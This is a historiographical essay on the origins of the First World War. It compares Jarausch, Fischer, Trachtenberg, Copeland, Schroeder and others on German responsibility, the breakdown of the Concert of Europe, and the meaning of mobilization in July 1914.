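- **A continental war.** Germany and Austria-Hungary would fight Russia and France. He liked this less, but the General Staff thought there was a good chance of winning, and he was prepared to accept it.
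- **A world war.** Britain would join in against Germany. He dreaded this outcome.

The plan depended on Austria-Hungary striking quickly, while Europe was still shocked by the murders, and then being friendly to everyone. But Austria-Hungary took nearly four weeks to send an ultimatum. Bethmann was also counting on Britain to help keep the war local, as it had in 1913, and by 27 July he saw that this was failing. Two days later he clumsily offered to take no French territory in Europe if Britain stayed neutral, and then pressed Vienna to stop at Belgrade and negotiate. Russia's general mobilization ended his efforts. In Jarausch's view, Germany used offensive methods for defensive reasons, and Bethmann took a gamble knowing the risks and lost.

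"Calculated" may be too generous, since Bethmann was relying on Britain to stay out and had no firm assurance from London. Still, Jarausch's account explains both Bethmann's boldness in early July and his alarm at the end of the month, which Fischer had trouble reconciling. Fischer dismissed the late appeals to Vienna as half-hearted and due only to the threat of British intervention. On Jarausch's account, that threat should have changed Bethmann's mind, because it made the risk greater than the one he had accepted.

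Much depends on how historians read one sentence in Riezler's entry for 8 July. Bethmann remarked that if war did not come, because the Tsar was unwilling or France advised peace, Germany would have the prospect of splitting the Entente. Fischer took this to mean that the chancellor expected war and thought a diplomatic success less likely. Jarausch introduces the sentence with his own words, "And better yet". Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, points out that in German Bethmann said they would "still" have that prospect, and concludes that splitting the Entente was second best. The grammar allows either reading, because people use "still" about a consolation prize but also when they hope to escape a danger.

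### What survived by the 1980s

By the 1980s few historians believed that Germany had planned the war in advance. Wehler, who agreed with Fischer on much else, had called that part of Fischer's argument misleading and indefensible in 1979. But most accepted that Germany bore the largest share of the responsibility, because it had encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and risked a European war by doing so. Geiss had even said in 1972 that Germany's "predominant part" was no longer open to debate. French historians were never as impressed. The change was greatest in West Germany, where a younger generation took up the history of the empire as a major field. In Berghahn's view, Fischer's books also helped prepare West Germans to accept their post-1945 frontiers.

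### Trachtenberg checks the footnotes

After 2010, many scholars came to see Germany as less guilty and the other powers as more so, partly because Christopher Clark and others had drawn attention to Serbia, Russia and France. Trachtenberg welcomed the change, but he began by looking up the documents that Fischer had cited, including the memorandum of December 1912 and two documents concerning the July Crisis.

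The first is a statement by Bethmann to the Prussian ministers on 30 July. Fischer quoted him as saying that Russia did not want war, that Austria had forced it to mobilize, and that Russian mobilization was not comparable to that of the western powers. Bethmann must have been talking about Russia's partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, because the Germans did not hear of the general mobilization until the next morning. Trachtenberg compared the passage with a telegram from the German ambassador in St Petersburg and found that Bethmann was repeating, at points nearly word for word, what the Russian foreign minister had said the day before. Bethmann then disputed it. The quotation is therefore not the admission it seems to be, that Germany did not need to respond to the Russian general mobilization with war. At least two later historians had taken the quotation from Fischer.

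The second is a letter of 18 July from Gottfried von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, to the ambassador in London. Fischer paraphrased Jagow as arguing that a struggle between "Teuton and Slav" was bound to come and that this was the best moment for it. The letter itself mentions no such struggle. Jagow wrote that Russia was not ready to fight now but would be in a few years, and concluded that Russia would probably stay out, so the war with Serbia could remain local.

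Trachtenberg also accuses Fischer and Röhl of selecting witnesses who reported a cheerful mood. Müller called the mood in Berlin "brilliant" when Russia mobilized, and a Bavarian officer saw beaming faces in the War Ministry. But Moltke had written on 28 July that the war would destroy civilization in most of Europe for decades, and Bethmann had told the ministers on 30 July that the powers had lost control and "the stone had started rolling".

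Stephen Schuker, a historian at the University of Virginia, defends Fischer in the same forum. According to Robert Jervis's introduction, Schuker thinks that Trachtenberg greatly exaggerates the problem, that Fischer worked under difficult conditions, and that his readings are usually convincing. That may be true of Fischer's work as a whole, but it is hard to see how it could justify his use of the statement of 30 July, because the dates alone rule out his interpretation. But none of these corrections changes the fact that Germany gave the blank cheque. They badly damage the claim that Germany wanted a European war from the start, and do much less damage to the claim that it knowingly risked one.

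### "Better now than later" in Paris and St Petersburg

Trachtenberg accepts that German policy was partly preventive. He denies that this makes Germany primarily responsible, because he finds people on the other side who also thought it was better to fight now than later.

His best evidence is French, and much of it comes from a 2009 book by the German historian Stefan Schmidt. Early in 1913 a British general reported that French soldiers thought it far better for France if a conflict were "not too long postponed". On 30 July 1914 General Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, wrote that strategically there would never be a better occasion. The same day, the Russian military attaché in Paris noticed "unconcealed joy" among the French general staff. Most strikingly, President Raymond Poincaré noted on 6 August that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an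 American offer of mediation, because France would then have to live with a Germany as powerful as ever.

These parallels are real, but some are weaker than they look. Castelnau privately thought that, in technical military terms, France would be better off waiting a year. Poincaré wrote his note three days after Germany had declared war on France, so, like the September Programme, it may reflect aims that formed only after the fighting started. Schmidt denied in his book that the French were thinking in terms of preventive war. According to one report of a 2011 London conference, he said that they did fight such a war. Mombauer, reporting on the same conference, wrote only that Schmidt described France as afraid of losing its great-power status and of being abandoned by an increasingly strong Russia.

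The evidence that Russia wanted an early war is weaker. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, said in November 1912 that war was unavoidable and that Russia would profit by starting it as soon as possible, according to a memoir published in 1935 by the prime minister who had opposed him. Trachtenberg does not think Sukhomlinov meant it, because in July 1914 he talked tough in meetings while privately letting the foreign minister know how weak the army was. Russia also had a reason to wait, since its armaments programme would not be complete until 1917. Its leaders were prepared to fight over Serbia, but that does not show that they wanted to fight soon.

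Schuker objects that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power there. "Only in Germany", he writes, did the "governing elite conjure up an excuse to strike first". His objection applies to Castelnau, a soldier, but not to Poincaré, a civilian who dominated French policy. Trachtenberg notes that Kennedy took what he apparently thought was a serious risk of war over Cuba, and that people admire him for it because the Soviet Union backed down. Trachtenberg asks whether the Germans are guilty of taking a similar risk only because the Russians did not back down.

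### Copeland's rankings

Copeland wants to know which outcomes each government preferred in 1914, because he thinks it is not enough to show that several were willing to fight. He ranks five outcomes for each government: the status quo, a negotiated peace, a local war in the Balkans, a continental war with allies, and a continental war without them. He leaves out Britain for simplicity. The table gives the rankings as he presents them, including the one he attributes to Trachtenberg.

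| | Germany, on Trachtenberg's view | Germany, on Copeland's view | France and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Local war | Continental war with allies | Negotiated peace |
| 2nd | Negotiated peace | Local war | Status quo |
| 3rd | Status quo | Negotiated peace | Local war |
| 4th | Continental war with allies | Status quo | Continental war with allies |
| Worst | Continental war without allies | Continental war without allies | Continental war without allies |

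If Trachtenberg is right, all the powers were playing a game of chicken. They preferred peace, but each risked war in the hope that the others would back down. If Copeland is right, Germany wanted war.

"Better now than later" meant different things in France and Germany. A French officer who thought Germany would attack within two years, and so preferred to fight while Russia was on his side, was choosing between war now and war later. Copeland argues that the Germans were choosing between war and a peace in which they would slowly fall behind Russia, and he counts only this kind of choice as preventive war. He adds that the French and Russians thought war was inevitable largely because Germany was making it so.

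Copeland relies mainly on two puzzles. The first is that Germany held Austria-Hungary back from attacking Serbia in the winter of 1912–1913 but urged it on in July 1914. Moltke told his Austrian counterpart in February 1913 that a European war had to come sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs". Copeland infers that Germany had been waiting until it was ready. The second puzzle is that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, although its troops would not attack in the east for weeks. He thinks Bethmann wanted to prevent Russia and Austria-Hungary from settling at the last moment. A German official apparently admitted to a neutral diplomat that his government's only fear was that Russia would give in. When the Kaiser tried to halt the advance in the west on 1 August, Moltke burst out that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

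The second puzzle is a good one, and Jarausch has no real answer to it. He says the generals forced the declarations of war through over Bethmann's strongest protests, whereas Copeland says Bethmann prepared the declaration against Russia and hid it from every general except Moltke. But the official's remark reached print at third hand, in the memoirs of the British ambassador to Russia. Moltke's outburst shows what he wanted, or perhaps only how he felt while the Kaiser was undoing the only war plan Moltke had.

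Other evidence suggests that Bethmann preferred a local war. On 5 July a general present at the Kaiser's discussions noted the prevailing opinion that Russia would not intervene, and a few days later Bethmann told his deputy that he expected to keep the conflict local. At three in the morning on 30 July he telegraphed Vienna that Germany refused to be dragged into a world conflagration. If he wanted a continental war, that telegram was a strange risk, because the Austrians might have done as he asked. Jarausch's ranking, with a local war first and a continental war as an acceptable second, fits more of the evidence about Bethmann than Copeland's does, though Copeland's fits Moltke rather well.

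### A choice made out of fear

If Copeland is right, the war of 1914 was not structurally inevitable, because a German government that preferred peace would have prevented it. Jarausch's account implies the same, since Bethmann could have declined to gamble. On 4 June 1914 he rejected a preventive strike in conversation with the Bavarian envoy, but on 6 July he promised to back Austria-Hungary whatever it did. Russia had not grown noticeably stronger in that month, but the archduke's murder had given Bethmann an opportunity and made him afraid to disappoint his ally.

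But Bethmann's reasons for taking the risk were mostly structural. He and Moltke feared what Russia would be able to do by 1917, and any other German leaders would have seen the same growth in Russia's railways and army. Copeland's account is the hardest on Germany's leaders and also the most structural, because he explains their choice almost entirely by the decline of German power. It also suggests that avoiding war in July would not have helped for long, since a government that wanted to fight before 1917 would have looked for another occasion. In Jarausch's account, by contrast, Bethmann might have been satisfied for some years with a humiliated Serbia and a divided Entente.

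Scholars disagree about how far Germany's position forced this fear on its leaders. Schuker points out that they had no intelligence that Russia would attack them once it had rearmed. Jervis, a political scientist, replies that the fear does not look unreasonable to him. Ferguson argues that Germany was losing the arms race because its political institutions kept it from spending more, and that its economy could have supported higher military spending. Moltke had said something similar at the palace in December 1912, when he blamed Germany's "limited financial resources" for the fact that its enemies were arming faster. If the German state had been able to pay for a bigger army, its leaders would have had less reason to fear their neighbours in 1917, even with the same borders.

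## Paul Schroeder and the breakdown of the European system

Copeland and Jarausch try to explain why Germany's leaders took such a risk in 1914. Paul Schroeder, an American historian of diplomacy, pointed out that European governments had always taken risks, and asked why earlier risks had so seldom led to a general war. His answer is probably the strongest case any historian has made that the war of 1914 was unavoidable. He thought the great powers had once followed habits and rules that kept their quarrels within limits, but had stopped doing so by 1914. He gave very little weight to railways or weapons.

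### A bridge in the wind

Schroeder first made the case in 1972, in the article *World War I as Galloping Gertie*. He was replying to the historian Joachim Remak, who had argued a year earlier that the war began as a third Balkan war. In Remak's view, Austria-Hungary and Serbia had a real quarrel, the great powers gambled over it as they had before, and this time the gamble failed. Schroeder thought this explanation was incomplete.

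Schroeder compared the breakdown of the European system to the collapse of Galloping Gertie, a suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State. The bridge opened in July 1940 and fell four months later in a wind of only about forty miles an hour. The wind set the deck twisting, and because of the bridge's design, the twisting deck drew more and more energy from the wind. Schroeder thought the European system failed in a similar way, because the devices that should have kept it steady under strain began to shake it apart. Governments relied on alliances for safety, for example, but the more a government needed its partners, the less it dared to restrain them.

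Schroeder also argued that the long peace before 1914 needed a special explanation, while the war itself hardly did, since great powers had fought one another for centuries. He developed this idea in "Necessary conditions and World War I as an unavoidable war", his chapter in the volume that Goertz and Levy edited. Austria, Prussia and Russia, whose quarrel started the war of 1914, had more experience than any other powers of quarrelling without fighting. Austria and Russia were rivals in the Balkans for a century and a half, yet between 1740 and 1914 they fought each other only in 1809 and 1812, when Napoleon drew them into half-hearted campaigns. Prussia and Russia had much the same record from 1762. Austria and Prussia fought two short wars over Germany, but they were allies again within thirteen years of the second.

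### What the Concert did

The Concert of Europe grew out of the settlement of 1815, when the powers that had defeated Napoleon feared that another great war would bring revolution. It had no permanent staff or written code. When a dispute threatened the peace, the great powers conferred, put pressure on whichever government seemed most likely to start a war, and looked for terms that none of them would find humiliating. A power with a grievance against a small state had to let the others help settle the dispute, but could expect them in return to make the small state behave.

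Schroeder gives several examples of collective pressure preventing war. It kept Russia from fighting the Ottoman Empire over Greece in the early 1820s and Austria over Bulgaria in the 1880s, and it kept France from going to war over the Near East in 1840. The powers repeatedly forced Greece and other Balkan states to give up campaigns for Ottoman territory, then stopped the Ottomans from taking revenge. They also managed the decline of weak states together, guaranteeing some, such as Belgium, and supervising the losses of others, such as the Ottoman Empire in the Balkans. The Concert failed to prevent the Crimean War of the 1850s, though Schroeder thought that it nearly succeeded and that nothing else could have prevented the war.

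In Schroeder's account, the powers were playing two games at once by the 1890s. In Europe they were like armed men at a high-stakes poker table, who limit the bets so that nobody facing ruin starts shooting. The competition for colonies and markets overseas was more like Monopoly, in which each player wanted exclusive control and won by driving others out. A great war over distant territory seemed unlikely, so the powers could gain by acting boldly.

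In *Prudence vs Recklessness* (Schroeder 2025), published after his death, he lists some twenty years of actions that he thought had worn the old rules away. Several of them bear directly on July 1914:

- Italy attacked the Ottoman Empire in 1911 to take Libya, and kept what it won.
- Russia sponsored a league of Balkan states in 1912, and the league's members went to war with the Ottomans that autumn.
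- Britain and Germany agreed in December 1912 to put off any Concert intervention until the Balkan states had fought their war to a finish.
- France gave Russia what Schroeder calls a blank cheque of its own in 1912, and confirmed it several times afterwards. He considered it a cardinal rule of crisis management that a power must be ready to restrain its allies as well as its opponents.
- Serbia encouraged revolutionary movements inside Austria-Hungary and secretly supported terrorism there, in breach of its treaty obligations.

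Britain, France, Russia, Italy, Japan and the United States, the most successful colonial powers of the period, all ended up fighting on the same side. As Schroeder insists, they cannot have gone to war over their colonial quarrels with one another. He argues that they carried habits from colonial competition into European politics. That is hard to prove, because no document shows a foreign minister applying to Austria what he had learned in Africa. Italy's war against the Ottomans is better evidence, since it weakened them just before the Balkan states attacked, and Serbia emerged from the fighting much larger.

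### Stealing horses

The 2025 collection of Schroeder's work on 1914, *Stealing Horses to Great Applause*, takes its title from another of his essays. The publisher traces the title to an old Spanish adage. English has a similar proverb, that one man may steal a horse while another may not look over the hedge.

Nearly every power except Austria-Hungary got away with aggression. Britain fought a badly run war of conquest in South Africa and gained territory. France broke international agreements to gain control of Morocco and also improved its position in Europe. Japan launched a preventive war on Russia and won. The United States took an empire from Spain, which had not threatened it. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, after administering it for thirty years, and gained little except Russian and Serbian resentment. In 1914 it tried to crush Serbia, a small neighbour that was subverting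 it, and most historians have held that this broke the international system.

Schroeder agreed that no great power can present a rival's client with demands designed to be refused and expect the other powers to carry on as before. He compared Germany and Austria-Hungary to two poker players who are losing, believe the game is rigged, and kick over the table. But he thought historians should judge the other powers by the same rules, and consider whether the principle Austria-Hungary acted on had already become normal.

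To show British readers how Serbia looked from Vienna, Schroeder asked them to imagine an independent Kingdom of Ireland where Belgium and the Netherlands are. This kingdom claims the Scots and Welsh as lost Irishmen, teaches its schoolchildren that much of Britain belongs to it, arms terrorists there, and has Germany as its protector. If one of those terrorists had shot the Prince of Wales, London surely would not have ignored it. The comparison explains why Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia, but it does not show that a British government would have risked a European war after the Irish had accepted almost all of its demands.

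His claim that Germany and Austria-Hungary acted with more restraint than any other great power between 1890 and July 1914 is also open to challenge. Germany seized Jiaozhou Bay from China in 1897, which set off a scramble among the powers for Chinese ports. Schroeder himself suspected that Germany and Austria-Hungary would have behaved worse than Britain or France if they had been freer to act. He needed only to show that they were losing under rules that others controlled, and his evidence for that is better. Germany tried both pressuring France and cooperating with it over Morocco, and neither worked. Austria-Hungary had the same experience with Russia in the Balkans.

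### Why Austria-Hungary mattered so much

Schroeder thought any stable balance of power in Europe had to include Austria-Hungary. Bismarck had understood that if the empire broke up, or ceased to be a great power, the consequences for Germany and the whole continent would be revolutionary. By 1914 the other governments widely expected one or the other to happen. The attitude in western Europe, as Schroeder puts it, was "Not our problem," and the governments made no plans for it.

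Schroeder found the other powers' indifference to Austria-Hungary's survival new and astonishing. Several powers, including Russia, had helped Austria survive earlier crises because they feared what would follow if it disappeared. Now Britain, France and Russia treated it as an appendage of Germany. When it expanded its Adriatic fleet, they counted the new ships as German strength, though they knew the ships were built against Italy. Even Germany helped to weaken Austria-Hungary by holding it back in the Balkans from 1910 to 1913. This restraint helped to keep the peace and improved German relations with Russia and Britain, but it added to the despair in Vienna.

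As further evidence of indifference, Schroeder points out that once the war began, the Allies planned to take far more territory from Austria-Hungary than from Germany, mainly to attract or reward smaller partners. But these were wartime aims and, like the September Programme that Fischer used, may not show what governments wanted before the war.

### The argument for an unavoidable war

Schroeder's 2005 chapter appeared alongside one by Lebow, who argues that the war depended heavily on chance. Schroeder accepts much of this, including that the assassination could easily have failed and that ministers considered and rejected other courses. But he compares Europe to an old car with bad brakes on a steep mountain road. The driver could avoid a crash by making many correct decisions, but if he keeps ignoring the danger, a crash eventually becomes inevitable.

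Schroeder begins with a counterfactual that he finds implicit in the majority view. Historians who say that Germany and Austria-Hungary caused the war by gambling in July assume that the two powers had a safer way to protect themselves. He complains that historians have researched the two governments' actions in great detail but have hardly tested this assumption.

Schroeder doubts the two alternatives usually proposed, that Germany should have been patient and relied on its growing economy, and that Austria-Hungary should have reformed itself. The more Germany traded, the more it had to lose from a naval blockade, which was Britain's main strategy in case of war. Austria had carried out many reforms, but a freer parliament made it harder to raise taxes for the army. Better treatment of the empire's Ukrainians would not have satisfied Russian nationalists, who wanted to annex the province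 where the Ukrainians lived. The two remedies also conflict. If Germany had restrained its ally to conciliate Russia, Austria-Hungary would have been weaker still. Reforms that strengthened Austria-Hungary would have made Germany look stronger to the Entente.

Schroeder argues that Germany and Austria-Hungary were losing a game they could not leave and that their rivals would not let them change. He says it is close to right, but too determinist, to conclude that a collision was therefore bound to come. Both powers had passed up better chances for war in 1904–1905, 1908–1909 and 1912–1913, so losing was evidently not enough to make them fight.

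Schroeder argues that although Europe was full of hatreds and rivalries, only Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary were prepared to start a general war, and only for a few specific reasons. He thinks diplomats knew of a remedy for each of these.

| | What it would fight over | What might have prevented this |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Another power's control of the Turkish Straits, or another humiliation in the Balkans like that of 1908–1909 | Concert diplomacy over the Straits, and a settlement with Serbia that came from Europe and not from Vienna |
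| Germany | An army decisively inferior to its enemies', or the loss of Austria-Hungary as an ally | Assurance that France and Britain would not support a Russian attack, and international support for Austria-Hungary |
| Austria-Hungary | Any further loss of standing, especially through Serbian provocation | A European investigation of the Sarajevo murders, with penalties that the powers would enforce on Serbia |

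The German remedy would not have required dissolving an alliance, since Bismarck had given Russia a comparable assurance in 1887 by promising not to support an Austrian attack on Russia. The European investigation is the most important remedy, because Serbia would not and probably could not investigate its own officers properly, and Russia would not let Austria-Hungary do it by force. If the powers had taken over the case, Austria-Hungary could have had satisfaction without a victory over Russia.

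Schroeder thinks leaders could not have taken these steps because each one required a government to give up an advantage for the sake of the system. France would have had to loosen its hold on Russia. Britain would have had to risk its friendship with Russia, which it valued mainly for the safety of its empire. Russia would have had to let Serbia be punished, and Austria-Hungary would have had to hand its case to governments that had ignored its interests for years. Any minister who went first, he writes, could expect to end his political career at home and "be laughed at and swindled abroad". He therefore considers the war *objectively* avoidable, because the means of preventing it existed, but *subjectively* unavoidable, because nobody in power could regard using them as sane policy.

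Schroeder illustrates this with five trains racing for a station. Three of them could collide, but their drivers have run this race before and know the signals and sidings. The trains crash because all five drivers have come to believe that slowing down would only lose them the race and is somebody else's job.

### Was it really unthinkable?

The best evidence for Schroeder's account is that none of the other powers tried to bring the Concert into action for twenty-five days after the assassination, although Austria-Hungary and Serbia had been on the brink of war at least four times in the previous five years. Trachtenberg noticed something similar while working on a different problem. Jervis and colleagues report that he was astonished at how little thought the continental governments gave to the terms of a settlement, and that he found neither Russia nor France had seriously considered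 how to punish Serbia without destroying its independence.

But the powers had much less than twenty-five days to act. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support a week after the murders, and Austria-Hungary then hid its plans. Britain or France would have had to propose a European investigation and persuade Austria-Hungary to accept it before Germany made that better offer. Schroeder finds it pitifully inadequate to say that vague Austrian assurances lulled the Entente. That seems too harsh, since Vienna was deliberately deceiving its governments.

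Schroeder also writes that nobody even considered joint action before or during the crisis. This overstates the case, because Grey, the British foreign secretary, repeatedly proposed a conference in late July. His proposals came after the ultimatum and fell well short of taking over Austria-Hungary's complaint, but they make it hard to maintain that conferences had become unthinkable.

Trachtenberg also has a simpler explanation for the inaction. The danger of war makes governments willing to compromise in a confrontation, so each side has a reason to hold out until the danger is acute. Governments would do this in any period, whatever they thought of the Concert. His account fits the final week better, when Bethmann began pressing Vienna to negotiate only after Britain looked likely to fight. It explains less well why Britain and France were so passive in early July, when they did not yet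 think they were in a confrontation.

Schroeder admits that his discussion of how the old methods could have worked in 1914 proceeds "more by assertion than by argument". He asks historians to research their counterfactuals as carefully as their facts, and his own claim about the European investigation needs the same research, especially evidence that Vienna might have accepted such an investigation.

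### Mahoney's diagram

In the same volume James Mahoney, a political scientist who works on the logic of historical explanation, reduces Schroeder's argument to a chain of three boxes:

1. A change in the culture of foreign policy
2. No adequate diplomacy
3. No peace

Each item is sufficient for the next. The step from the second to the third is equivalent to the claim that adequate diplomacy was necessary for peace. If peace could not last without adequate diplomacy, the lack of it was enough to end peace.

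The causal chain, put this simply, has exceptions. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia drop its opposition to the annexation of Bosnia. Russia gave in without getting the conference it had wanted, and Europe stayed at peace. Schroeder sees a last trace of Concert practice in that crisis too, but Russia's weakness seems to have mattered more. Inadequate diplomacy leads to war only if both sides refuse to back down, which depends partly on who is in charge.

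The first step has a similar problem, and Mahoney notes that Schroeder is not fully explicit about it. In the winter of 1913–1914 Russia objected when a German general, Otto Liman von Sanders, took command of Ottoman troops at Constantinople. The powers settled the matter with a face-saving formula, and Schroeder cites it as a success for the Concert's methods. Since such diplomacy still worked that winter, a change of culture that had happened well before then cannot have been enough to rule it out by July. Schroeder could reply that Russia had partners who wanted to keep it content, while only Germany cared about Austria-Hungary. But that would mean the powers could still cooperate and had decided that Austria-Hungary was not worth the trouble, which looks much more like a choice.

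Mahoney draws another diagram for Schroeder's attack on the majority view. If conditions in Europe were enough to make Germany reckless, and the war could not have happened without those conditions, then German recklessness loses most of its importance as a cause. The argument is weakest in assuming that the conditions were enough. Schroeder himself says that the two powers had let several earlier opportunities pass, so something more than their general predicament must have led them to act in 1914.

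### Do abandoned rules count as structure?

Most structural accounts of 1914 rely on conditions anyone could have measured at the time. In another chapter of the same volume, the political scientist William Thompson combines four such measures: the density of disputes between rivals, the division of the powers into blocs, Britain's relative decline, and the size of the leading continental army. His combined index mostly stays between 0.2 and 0.35 from 1815 to the early 1890s, then climbs to 0.665 for 1910–1913. Schroeder also cites such facts, especially Germany's position between France and Russia and the army Russia planned for 1917. He uses them to explain why leaders were afraid, but he attributes the failure to keep the peace to those leaders' beliefs about how a sensible government behaves.

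Those beliefs still count as structure, at least for the people in office in July 1914, because none of them could change the beliefs alone. Jervis says countries on the brink of war are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. One player cannot escape the dilemma by trusting the other, and likewise neither Grey nor Sazonov could restore the Concert by behaving as if it still existed.

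But Jervis's students sometimes ask who put the players in that situation. In Schroeder's account, the players did it themselves. Governments could not choose Germany's location, but they did choose to give Russia unconditional support or to let the Balkan states go to war. If the rules of 1890 had still been in force, the same geography and much the same weapons might have produced another crisis and another conference instead of a war. So even if Schroeder is right, the war was structurally inevitable only for a short time. The leaders of July 1914 inherited a situation they could not repair in a few weeks, but their predecessors, and some of the same men a few years earlier, could have kept it from getting so bad.

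Schroeder says different leaders would have done no better, because the belief that cooperation was for fools was universal. Yet he also writes that Austria-Hungary was the last and most reluctant power to give up the Concert, and that even in July 1914 its leaders hoped to follow a quick war on Serbia with a general understanding with Russia.

### The crises that ended peacefully

Critics can reasonably ask how a broken system got Europe through several crises from 1905 on without a general war. Schroeder replied in 1972 that a system which escapes disaster so often is probably heading for one. On its own this is not a good answer, because if he treats both peace and war as signs of breakdown, no evidence could count against him.

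Schroeder's later work gives a better explanation. He argues that the settlements themselves used up what was keeping the peace, because Austria-Hungary bore most of the losses. In 1913 it agreed not to fight, and was left with a larger Serbia to face and almost no friends in the Balkans. By early 1914 its leaders had decided they could not tolerate another such outcome. This argument can be checked against events, and it fits the Balkan Wars well. The Bosnian crisis is an exception, since Austria-Hungary won and it was Russia that resolved never to back down again. In both cases, though, a peaceful ending made the loser less willing to give way next time.

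John Röhl also thinks historians have overrated the stability of the system. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), he argues that the great powers came very close to a general war in late 1912, and that the threat of British intervention stopped Germany at the last minute. That supports Schroeder's view that the peace was fragile, but not his explanation of why. If Röhl is right, a clear British warning could also have kept the peace in 1914.

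### Anderson and the revival of the case

Since Schroeder's death in 2020, his work on 1914 has reached a wider public through Perry Anderson, a British Marxist who admires it although Schroeder was a conservative. Progressive Geographies' *Paul W. Schroeder, America's Fatal Leap* (2025) describes Schroeder as a natural supporter of American leadership in the world. Anderson's *Disputing Disaster* (2024) examines six historians of the war's origins, among them Schroeder, Fischer and Christopher Clark, who like Schroeder moved attention from Germany to Austria-Hungary and the Balkans. In February 2025 Verso published two volumes of Schroeder's essays with introductions by Anderson. The volume on 1914, *Stealing Horses to Great Applause*, includes a long, previously unpublished paper on the conflict as "the last 18th-century war", according to a bookseller's description.

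Hew Strachan, a leading historian of the war, reviewed Perry Anderson's *Disputing Disaster* in History Today. He says Anderson puts systemic origins ahead of the events of July, and traces the war to the collapse of the Concert and the new imperialism that began around 1885. Of the six historians in the book, Strachan thinks Schroeder best represents this position. He is not persuaded that it is new, because historians have argued about long-term origins since Germany published its documents in the 1920s. He also regrets that Anderson leaves out Samuel Williamson, whose book on Austria-Hungary, in Strachan's view, did more than any other to end the fixation on Germany.

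Strachan thinks Schroeder engaged with international relations theory with far more sophistication than Clark did. Yet he finds that neither historian has had much effect on the theory, and that theorists who use 1914 as a case study remain "stubbornly wedded to the Fischer thesis". This is surprising, because Schroeder offered the kind of systemic explanation that many of them look for.

In a review of *Disputing Disaster*, Daniel Lazare objects that Anderson ignores left-wing observers who understood at the time what was causing the war. Socialists did blame imperialism as early as 1915, but Schroeder's argument is different. He thought that a quarter of a century of competing for markets and colonies had taught governments to stop caring whether the other powers survived. He did not think they fought the war over the markets or colonies themselves.

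## Did mobilization mean war? Marc Trachtenberg's reassessment

Schroeder argued that the war came about because European governments had lost their habits of restraint over a generation. Marc Trachtenberg tested the better-known explanation, Tuchman and Taylor's "war by timetable", against the documents from the last days of July.

Trachtenberg published his answer, "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914", in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1990–1991. A fuller version, "The Coming of the First World War: A Reassessment", appeared in his 1991 book *History and Strategy*. He returned to the question in his 2017 essay for the forum by Jervis and colleagues.

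### What he denies

The timetable story combines two claims. The first is that German mobilization led straight to an attack. The second is that the politicians did not understand this, or understood it too late, and so lost control of events to their generals. People who accept the first claim tend to assume the second, because they find it hard to believe that leaders would knowingly take a step that made a European war almost certain.

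Trachtenberg accepts the first claim and denies the second. He thinks the main decision-makers knew by late July that if Russia ordered general mobilization, Germany would go to war within days. If he is right, the governments chose war, though they may have chosen badly or thought the alternatives were worse.

Trachtenberg rejects only the idea that the war was inadvertent. He does not claim that the war plans were harmless or that the Russian mobilization was unimportant, and he doubts that Germany wanted a European war.

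### Why Germany could not mobilize and wait

"Mobilization" meant different things in different countries. The times below are the Russian General Staff's estimates of 1913.

| Army | Time to assemble | Could it mobilize and then wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 days against Russia | No. Its plan began with an attack in the west in the first days |
| Austria-Hungary | 16 days | Yes, on the Russian border, though it was already at war with Serbia |
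| Russia | 13 to 15 days | Yes, probably for weeks |

Germany could not wait because it planned to beat France before Russia was ready. Schlieffen had allowed about forty days to defeat France, and by 1914 the Russians expected to assemble their army in about fifteen. Even if both countries mobilized on the same day, a small German force would have to hold the east for about twenty-five days. If Germany let Russia start ten days earlier, that force would have to hold for about thirty-five. If Germany waited until the Russians had finished, it would have to divide its army between the two fronts and give up the plan.

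By this calculation, Germany could tolerate a delay of a day or two, but two weeks would be ruinous. The generals had little margin because they were not confident of winning even on schedule. Trachtenberg cites the historian Stig Förster, who reports that internal General Staff studies had concluded that surrounding and destroying the French army was "absolutely unachievable". In May 1914 the Austrian chief of staff, Conrad, asked Moltke what he would do if the western campaign failed and the Russians attacked in the east. Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could.

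The plan to take Liège, a fortress city in eastern Belgium, left even less time. Moltke had decided not to march through the Netherlands, so more than half a million men had to pass Liège through the narrow gap between the Dutch border and the Ardennes. He planned to seize the city by surprise at the very beginning, with troops who did not have to wait for their reservists. German soldiers crossed into Belgium on 4 August, the third day of mobilization. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) cites Liège as an example of an attack meant to forestall the other side's preparations, since the Germans apparently wanted to arrive before the Belgians could organize a defence.

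Bethmann seems not to have heard of the plan to seize Liège until 31 July, so he did not know exactly how few days he would have after mobilizing. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that the civilians were uninformed. But he knew the general position. About a week before the end of the crisis, he said that if Russia mobilized there could hardly be any more talking, because "we have to strike immediately in order to have any chance of winning". Fischer quotes this remark in his second book, although it fits badly with his own claim that Bethmann thought a Russian general mobilization need not lead to war.

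Other governments understood the problem too. Grey, the British foreign secretary, said during the crisis that Germany could not be expected to throw away "the advantage of time". In St Petersburg, *A Russian Assessment of German Policy, 1912-1914*, translated by Mark's Russian Military History, assumed that Germany would make its main attack against France and stay on the defensive in the east.

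Russia and Austria-Hungary were in a different position, because neither had to win quickly somewhere else first. In the winter of 1912–1913 they had kept reinforced armies facing each other for months across the border of Galicia, Austria-Hungary's province next to Russia, and then sent the extra men home. On 29 July 1914 Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, told the German ambassador that mobilization in Russia was far from meaning war and that the army could stand under arms for weeks without crossing the frontier. He had an interest in saying so, but the Russian army's slowness makes his claim plausible. Russia had promised France an early offensive, but only if Germany attacked.

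Austria-Hungary also had some freedom to change direction. Conrad had one deployment plan for a war with Serbia alone and another for a war that included Russia. *The First World War*, the history of the monarchy's last years, reports that he needed to know by the fifth day of mobilization which war he was fighting. Until then he could stop or reroute his trains without significant delay. So although mobilization schedules were rigid, Austria-Hungary had planned for several days of political uncertainty.

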